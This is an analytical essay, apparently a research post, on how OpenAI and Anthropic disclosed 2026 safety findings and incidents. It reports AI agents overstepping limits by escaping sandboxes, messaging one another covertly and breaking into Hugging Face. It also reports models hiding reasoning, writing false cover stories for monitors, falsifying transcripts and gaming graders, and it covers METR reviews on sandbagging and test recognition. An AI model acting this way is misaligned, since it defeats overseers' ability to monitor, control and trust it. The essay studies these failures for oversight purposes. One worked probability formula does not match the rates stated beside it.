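On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had doubts about unreleased models, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal discussions. These people said the models were far more capable than anything on sale and had become difficult, "if not impossible," to contain or control in internal tests, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous They Can't Control* (2026). Some models hid their reasoning completely, while others wrote a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them.

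Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They also disagreed about whether to keep future models for internal use only, Daily Sabah reports. Several employees said their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared leaders would put profit ahead of safety.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". Axios reported no response from executives to the allegation about profit, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. In their replies as reported, neither company disputes the claims about hidden reasoning.

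Two dozen is a lot of sources for a news story, so it is very unlikely that one disgruntled employee invented the doubts. But even if they had all worked at Anthropic, they would have been only about half of 1% of its roughly 5,300 employees at the end of September. They could also be most of the people who run the relevant tests. Without knowing their jobs, we can't tell whether they represent a fringe or the experts, or how many saw the test results themselves and how many only heard about them from colleagues, as Sutskever did with some of his claims.

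Interviews like these can show that people have doubts, but not what the internal documents contain. The companies' written findings may be as alarming as the interviews, in which case the reporting system worked and the staff disagree with the decision that followed. Managers may instead have softened the findings before passing them to their superiors. Axios's sources could give the same account of a test in either case.

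Some published documents partly agree with the sources. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released a week earlier, disclosed that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its chain of thought in some tests, as Zvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic's August risk report described an unreleased "Model 2", which staff used heavily and which brought a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Neither disclosure goes as far as calling a model "impossible to control". The companies may have softened their accounts, the sources may have exaggerated, or they may have been describing different models.

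### Findings that stopped work

OpenAI's conduct since August 2026 shows that bad findings can reach the people in charge and change what they do. When the company could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, it slowed the model's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI wrote that "a significant number of workloads" were still on hold until they met stricter security requirements. Anthropic, by contrast, said in August that it would not need to pause for its own models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

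OpenAI stopped work again on its most capable models after September 20, when a model in training got around the company's network restrictions. A second model that monitors training had triggered an alert, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 and cut the models off from the internet.

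During that pause, OpenAI also announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. The announcement came on September 28, the day before its annual developer conference. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that researchers had raised concerns and that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI wasn't satisfied with how well it stayed within its authorization or how it told users about its work. This is good evidence that internal findings affected the decision, since the company named the faults and gave up a product launch at an awkward time.

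It is harder to tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard to its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released 50 days later, on November 17. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was only days before Anthropic's listing. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This resembles one of the two faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. The new model may still have been a large improvement on GPT-6.1, but readers would need both models' scores on the same tests to know.

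In Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, Jain also said that "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar". She added that development inside the company must be safe too, but her wording suggests that a model could fail the test for release and still be acceptable for staff to use. Shelving GPT-6.1 therefore protected customers but did not necessarily end the risk inside OpenAI.

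OpenAI has since given written findings a formal role. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day as the GPT-6.1 announcement, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by earning rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. On November 18, OpenAI said that its safety cases would slow releases but give it more confidence, according to IT之家.

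A safety case that can stop a training run is more useful than a document that only describes the run, but it also gives the team that wants to continue a reason to make the case look good, as Campbell's law predicts. OpenAI could reduce this risk by having people outside the team write the case or try to refute it.

All these decisions came within three months of the attack on Hugging Face, while politicians and journalists were watching OpenAI closely. They show that safety findings can prevail in those conditions, but not how often findings prevailed in 2024 or 2025, or whether they will once attention moves elsewhere.

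### Do companies exaggerate the danger?

Some critics think that AI companies exaggerate how dangerous their products are, because a model that could break through a bank's defenses must also be very powerful, which attracts customers and investors. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to get regulations that suited it. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, *Particularly dangerous* (Kutuzov, 2026) asked whether the company was trying to build public interest before its stock market listing. *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Fortune, 2026) suggested that the decision could benefit the company in the long run. The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that talk of existential risk has long helped Anthropic stand out from its competitors.

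The usual precedent is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI withheld in February 2019 because people might use it to produce fake news. Some researchers thought this was a sensible precaution and others dismissed it as publicity, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The warning looks exaggerated in hindsight, but a company that is honestly unsure will sometimes give warnings that prove unnecessary.

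If companies do exaggerate, their warnings tell us less. Suppose that 20% of new models are seriously dangerous, and that a candid company warns about 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the others. A warning then raises the chance of danger from 20% to 69%. If half of all companies warn about every model regardless, the same warning raises it only to about 30%:

P(danger | warning) = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.55) ≈ 0.30

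Evidence that outsiders can check is much harder to explain away as marketing. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of security flaws in operating systems and browsers. Software makers can confirm a flaw by reproducing it. They couldn't review thousands quickly, but a random sample would be enough to estimate how many are real. If experts confirmed 90 of 100 reported flaws drawn at random, the share of real flaws would very probably be between 82% and 95%.

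The kind of danger a company reports also matters. Reporting that a model is very good at hacking advertises the product, whereas reporting that it broke into another company because of a badly set up test mostly embarrasses the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made admissions of the second kind. Costs matter too, although a company can overstate those as well. On November 30 OpenAI cited the competitive cost of its September pause as a reason for rules that would bind its rivals, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

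Readers can also test a company's safety claims by comparing what it tells different audiences. If Anthropic used danger to attract investors, its prospectus should have emphasized that danger. Zvi thinks the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. The State of AI treats the same passages as unusually serious admissions, because Anthropic could be legally liable for them. The two readings differ on how frank the prospectus was, but both count against the idea that Anthropic used fear to sell shares.

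Some claims benefit a company whether readers find them impressive or alarming. On November 22 OpenAI published figures on its progress in pretraining, measured by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, used them in an essay to argue for common limits on AI development, and Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. But InfoCom reports that the figures come from the company's internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. Pachocki acknowledged that they are hard to compare between laboratories. An outside evaluator could partly solve these problems by measuring several companies' models on the same unpublished text.

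## What developers knew about the 2026 incidents, and when they said it

Outsiders can check the facts of a break-in more easily than the capabilities of a company's unreleased models, because a break-in happens on a particular day and the victim often has its own records of it. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all had incidents in which a model did something its developer had not authorized. Four dates help show how well a company reported an incident: when it happened, when the company discovered it, when it told those affected, and when it told the public.

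A long delay in discovering an incident suggests poor monitoring. If the company discovered the incident but disclosed it much later, it knew and kept quiet in the meantime, possibly for good reasons.

### Seven cases and their dates

Dashes mark missing dates, and some delays are ranges because only the month is known.

| Incident | Event | Company discovered it | Affected party told | Public told | From event to public disclosure |
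|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 21 | 10 days |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | August | September 10 | — | — |
| Anthropic: first three breaches | From April | — | — | July 30 | 91 to 120 days for the earliest |
| Anthropic: fourth breach | — | — | — | By September 10 | — |
| Anthropic: US visa applications | May and August | — | — | October | At least 123 days for the earliest |
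| Meta | — | — | — | First week of August | — |
| Google | May | — | — | About September 19 | 111 to 141 days |

OpenAI took nine days to trace the break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents, and announced this a day later. It took 84 days to tell the Australian government about the incident at the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI didn't know about the incident for the first 44 to 74 of those days, then knew about it for the remaining 10 to 40 without telling the government.

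Such delays are common. Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security products, collected 59 public reports of agents causing harm their operators did not intend. The median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* Only 24% of the reports fully disclosed the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version.

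The true median delay is probably longer than 70 days. Manifold's list ran to October 30, so it could include an incident from September 1 only if someone disclosed it within 59 days, and it omits incidents that companies are still keeping secret. The 70 days also include both the time it took to notice an incident and the time it took to report it.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

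OpenAI did not know about the break-in while it was happening, but some staff had known for weeks that agents were getting around their restrictions. The dates come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published on August 26.

Around May 26, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another on an internal software service and reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On June 27, a security alert led responders to a hacking evaluation in which agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

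The service crashed late on July 4, and the next day responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI shut it down, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and privately told the software's maker about the flaw. OpenAI resumed hacking evaluations on July 7. Agents were back on the internet on July 8, and three days later they broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance when the company rebuilt the service. But responders had found the board on June 27. Downs described this kind of information loss. It may have happened without anyone hiding anything, since the on-call staff could have regarded the messages as an oddity of one test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as both missing warning signs and failing to act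 on them. The June 27 decision was a failure to act, because staff saw the problem and let the evaluation continue.

OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but staff received an alert on June 27 and the evaluation continued. OpenAI's new rule addresses this more directly by requiring staff to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring itself still has weaknesses. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a three-week test.

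### How OpenAI traced the attack to itself

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and it reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

On July 19, an alert warned OpenAI of suspicious activity in its research systems. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. When OpenAI reported this to Hugging Face on July 20, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the address of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

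One day is fast, and OpenAI deserves credit for contacting Hugging Face before it knew the full story. But Hugging Face already had a clue pointing to OpenAI, so OpenAI probably couldn't have kept its role secret for long. The case is therefore weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI would report an incident that no victim had noticed.

OpenAI described its July 21 statement as preliminary, and parts of it changed. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that by July 30 OpenAI had added that its agents also accessed four other services. In the original statement, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, OpenAI blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable prerelease model". In its August report, OpenAI said that the second model had driven most of the attack and called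 it an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release, though the July wording could easily have led readers to think the model was about to go on sale.

OpenAI also said that Astra was not involved. In its August report, OpenAI disclosed that another model from Astra's family had regained control of the internal software service on July 19. This happened after the Hugging Face attack, so the earlier statement was true, but anyone trying to judge Astra would have wanted to know about it.

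*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that such changes are not a failure of reporting as long as the company dates and explains them. This seems right, because companies would publish much later if they had to get every detail correct the first time.

### What METR could and couldn't check

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate the agents' behavior. Their 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their assignment.

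| Question | OpenAI's report | METR's investigation |
|---|---|---|
| What period does it cover? | April to July, plus OpenAI's later response | Almost entirely July 7–13 |
| Which models took part? | Mainly the research prototype, with some GPT-5.6 Sol | About 95% of the agents ran the prototype and 5% ran Sol |
| Why did they attack Hugging Face? | They thought it might hold material relevant to their tests | Mainly to learn how the scoring software worked |
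| How did staff respond to earlier warnings? | Dates of alerts and decisions | Outside the scope |

According to both accounts, agents in a hacking evaluation communicated without permission, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to do better on their tests. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

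METR also looked at why the agents did this. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, a flaw that the test's creators estimate affects 30–40% of its targets. These agents looked for a general method of fooling the scoring software. In their written reasoning, they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but they joined it anyway.

Some agents also tried to falsify the transcripts of their own actions because they wrongly believed that a grader would read them. METR found successful fakes in about 7% of the transcripts. These were all small, obvious experiments, but METR couldn't rule out having missed subtler ones. Investigators rely on transcripts to reconstruct what a model did, so if agents can alter them, a company could describe its records honestly and still be wrong about what happened.

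### METR's access

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis.

OpenAI at first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this selection was incomplete, OpenAI supplied transcripts from a much larger set of agents that had used the message board, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR then took 100 messages at random, tried to find the action in the transcripts that had produced each one, and estimated that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This was a good check because METR didn't have to trust OpenAI's claim that the data were nearly complete.

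The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues analyzed them with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found that Sol's analyses often reflected the viewpoint of the agent under review, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. They checked what they could by hand but expected some errors remained. They couldn't question the research prototype because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

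OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators said they had noted every redaction that was important to their conclusions, including one about how OpenAI had trained and used the prototype. They admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They said this worry had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

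METR's work is strong evidence about what the agents did between July 8 and July 13, but it provides almost no independent evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew. The dates of the warnings in May, June and July come from OpenAI alone. They are believable because they embarrass the company, but OpenAI could have left out other warnings.

Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, said that, as far as they knew, everyone who examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can demand documents and testimony. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* asked for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. METR can't compel anyone to provide information, and it might have learned much less if it had refused OpenAI's terms.

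### The Senate's questions

On September 9 Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Hawley accused the company of having "redacted many important details" and of recklessly continuing its tests after detecting rogue behavior, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). He asked the company to answer 16 questions and provide internal records by October 1.

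His complaint about redactions doesn't necessarily contradict METR's statement, which covered only information important to METR's conclusions. A senator investigating whether OpenAI was negligent needs different details, such as who decided on June 27 to let the evaluation continue. OpenAI's dates partly support the second accusation, because the tests continued after staff had seen agents break the rules. Whether this was reckless depends on what the staff understood at the time, which the public record doesn't show.

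Hawley said Altman declined an invitation to testify at the subcommittee's hearing on September 30 (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). METR's president, Chris Painter, did testify. In his written statement, he stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). He urged companies and the government to publish more about incidents, the abilities of advanced models and how well safeguards work (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Several senators supported him, but the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

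### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic announced its first three breaches on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's admission. The company blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, a firm that runs hacking tests for AI developers, for the mistaken claim that its models had no internet access. Without the date of discovery, readers can't tell whether Anthropic was slow to notice the breaches or slow to report them.

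On September 10, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth breach, which Anthropic's first, narrower search had missed. This breach is easier to interpret. Anthropic's first announcement was incomplete because the company hadn't looked hard enough, and the company corrected it.

In October Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department website in May and August. The model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load, so the model used the real one. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic itself reported this to the government. The government had not processed any of the applications, and the State Department said that the model had not compromised its systems.

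It is a good sign that Anthropic reported such a harmless and rather embarrassing incident. But the August applications came after Anthropic had publicly admitted that its models were reaching real systems during tests. Either it hadn't yet noticed the May applications, or it had noticed them and failed to fix the cause.

Meta confirmed in the first week of August that one of its models had also compromised an outside system during an Irregular test. Irregular said that the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". OpenAI has said that its Irregular case was separate from the Hugging Face attack. Irregular refused to say whether the problem had affected other clients, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). Each developer could therefore report its own case honestly while the public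 still didn't know how many cases there were. A testing contractor may be the only organization that knows the total, and confidentiality agreements may stop it from telling anyone.

Google confirmed its May incident in September, more than three months later, after a press report. Of the seven cases, this is the clearest example of a company telling the public only once journalists had found out. Google may have told those affected privately before then, and it may have been planning an announcement.

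### Were the delays justified?

The need to investigate is a good reason to delay a full report, but a much weaker reason to delay saying that an incident happened. On July 20 OpenAI had good evidence that its agents were involved, but it couldn't have published a full account that day because it didn't yet know about every service they had used. It instead published a short preliminary statement, corrected it, and released the technical report 36 days later. Other companies could do the same.

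Victims may also need a private warning so they can protect themselves before attackers learn about a weakness. Jack Nelson, the security chief at the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that customer safety should come first and that this may mean contacting users before going public. That reasoning supports OpenAI's decision on July 6 to tell the maker of the flawed software about the problem without announcing it, but it doesn't explain the Medicare delay, because the Australian government was the one that needed the private warning.

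The last defense is that companies will disclose less if they are punished for voluntary disclosures. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explained in September that no general federal law in the United States required developers to tell the public about dangerous behavior by their models. Much of what the public knows therefore depends on companies choosing to disclose it. OpenAI's admission led to a Senate investigation and a lawsuit, which the company calls "completely without merit". David Krueger, who founded an advocacy group that opposes the race to build AI that could replace humans, said of OpenAI, "Let's not celebrate them for telling us about it."

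A simple calculation shows when a company gains by hiding an incident. Suppose that disclosing it costs the company D in lawsuits and lost business. If the company hides it, outsiders discover it with probability q, and the company then pays D plus an extra penalty F for the concealment. On average, hiding costs q(D + F), so disclosure is cheaper when:

F > D × (1 − q) / q

Suppose that disclosing an incident does a developer some harm, D, and that being caught hiding it brings the same harm plus a penalty. If outsiders have a 90% chance of discovering the incident, a penalty of just over 11% of D is enough to make disclosure the better choice, but at a 20% chance the penalty must be more than four times D. Hugging Face had detected the attack and had a clue to its source, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence. Developers have a much stronger incentive to hide an incident that no victim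 notices.

Regulators can raise the penalty for concealment, use audits to make discovery more likely, or go easier on companies that report promptly. They can still hold those companies liable for the damage. Hawley wants developers to pay for harm their systems cause, and a company could owe Hugging Face for its losses but avoid any further fine because it reported them within a day.

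## What reviewers found when they checked Anthropic's reports against internal data

Nobody outside Anthropic has an independent record of how its unreleased models behave or how fast its research is moving, whereas Hugging Face had its own record of the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Since 2025, however, Anthropic has let METR compare several of its safety reports with internal material. Other developers have allowed less comparison of this kind, so METR's findings can't be used to rank the companies. A developer's reports may have no known faults only because it hasn't let anyone check them.

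### The 2025 report on sabotage

In a pilot report on the models it was selling in summer 2025, Anthropic concluded there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that they would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on bad goals of their own. It argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes and couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during them. It also thought the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

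For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by Anthropic staff and sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests. METR also interviewed key employees. It asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring, what caused a "deceptive AI persona" in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

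METR agreed with the overall conclusion and with Anthropic's judgment on each of nine routes to sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of later models. Its main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. A model may have to write out a complicated plan, but it could act on a simple bad motive, or notice that it is being tested, without writing anything about it. METR thought Anthropic might therefore have been overconfident about its monitoring, though METR still considered such behavior unlikely in Opus 4.

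Anthropic had also argued that a model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because people give weak models less to do. METR replied that a misaligned model might underperform to mislead researchers about long-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues, and METR says Anthropic addressed many of the original ones in its published report. The public therefore got a report that METR had already helped to correct. A report that no outsider has reviewed could easily contain more faults.

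### The Claude Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in a sabotage report dated February 11, 2026. METR read an unredacted version, including five passages missing from the public version. METR also had a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR agreed in March that the risk was very low but not negligible. It had more doubts about the argument this time, and considered several supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. Its main objection was that Opus 4.6 might have recognized Anthropic's alignment tests and behaved better in them. METR also knew of some minor misbehavior that the tests hadn't caught, which suggested they might have missed other problems.

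METR said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic had much less of this evidence when it wrote its report. Models used only inside the company never provide this evidence, so weak alignment tests are a bigger problem for them.

### The August 2026 report on misalignment

On August 14 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering its systems up to mid-July. The company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). It also conceded much of METR's objection from March. Anthropic wrote that models might recognize tests more consistently than researchers believed, and might understand more about how people monitor them (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*).

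METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on October 20. The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight" because they relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi writes that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

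This is a weaker check than the first two. Reviewers who read only the internal report can find gaps in its argument and differences from the public version, but they can't tell whether its drafters left out or misdescribed any test results.

The August report also disclosed an error in an area METR hadn't examined. Anthropic's classifiers, the software that screens conversations for dangerous requests, had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months. Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is. METR's review of the February risk report had left out the sections on these weapons, partly because METR lacks expertise in them. Anthropic could have kept quiet about the gap, and Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought better of the company for volunteering a lot of alarming information in the August report, though he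 assumed it hadn't silently left out the worst.

### The survey of 16 employees

METR was more critical of Anthropic's claims about automated research. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was very low. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that the company could no longer use them to rule anything out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

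METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the most reassuring answer available to the 16 surveyed employees was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%, so Anthropic couldn't have concluded that the risk was very low even if all 16 had chosen that answer straight away.

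Anthropic wrote in its risk report that none of the 16 participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Five had first given a different answer, which Anthropic had disclosed in the model's system card. The company contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had lowered their opinion of the model on reflection.

METR learned from correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that 15 employees put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer. Nobody could have found this mistake by reading the published documents. METR considered it a significant fault in how Anthropic had presented its evidence and expected the company to correct it.

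One missing answer makes little difference to the risk. The one-sided follow-up seems more serious to me than the miscount, but METR rated it a minor issue.

Anthropic followed up on the five alarming answers but not the eleven reassuring ones. If two of the eleven had also misread the question, Anthropic would not have found out. Dibble's participants similarly doubted a test only after scoring badly on it. METR saw summaries of the follow-ups and found no sign of strong pressure, but people may still give a more reassuring answer in conversation than on a form.

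The wording may have influenced the answers too. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model needed a stricter tier of safeguards. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research also didn't rule out a large speedup. If models did all the engineering and ran and analyzed every experiment, progress could become much faster even with people still choosing the direction.

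METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and months of public use with no credible reports that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its report didn't adequately support it. METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option such as "<1% chance". It also recommended measures that might give earlier warning, such as the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms over time.

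### How much faster do employees think they work?

Anthropic has also asked its staff how much AI speeds them up, and they estimated a fourfold gain from Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be as well off with no AI if every technical employee did four hours' work in each hour. The post considers a gain that large very unlikely.

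By October, employees using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that the figures came from informal Slack polls and that METR treated them as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and faster employees don't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

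Suppose that AI makes half of the work on a new model 12 times as fast and leaves the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, unchanged. The overall speed-up is:

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8

An employee who does only the first kind of work could truthfully report a 12-fold gain while the company moves less than twice as fast. People may also exaggerate. In a METR (2026) survey of AI users, the median participant reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of the change in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times.

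Counts of code have similar problems. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that each researcher was getting more than twice as much done. But he assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

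Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the figure at 26% for August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index could share their blind spots. The index also doesn't measure how fast the work goes, so it can't show whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold for the speed of research.

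### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

That threshold is an early warning. Anthropic reaches it when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its AI development.

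In the public version of the August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

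Anthropic's public statement matched its best guess, so this isn't evidence of lying. But the disclosure was selective. Readers would have thought the company had ruled out a factor of 2, which its own experts considered plausible, and Anthropic could have prevented this by adding one sentence.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, which is supposed to come before the danger is high. Anthropic had also rated the risk "low", though ai.rud.is found the company less confident than in February because its best task-based tests could no longer distinguish between its strongest models.

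Anthropic's system cards gave further estimates that autumn.

| Published in 2026 | Document | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Risk report, public version | Less than 2 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| By early November | Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| November 5 | METR's study | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |

The Opus figure comes from Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. "At least 1.5" is a lower bound, so it doesn't conflict with the higher numbers. The August statement was also only about AI's effect on research, whereas METR's 1.9 is the total change in the pace of progress, whatever caused it.

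### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates that the work was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The reviewers held around 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, staff numbers and the company's spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

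The main measurement of how fast Anthropic's models are improving uses the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. Since October 2025, the models' scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

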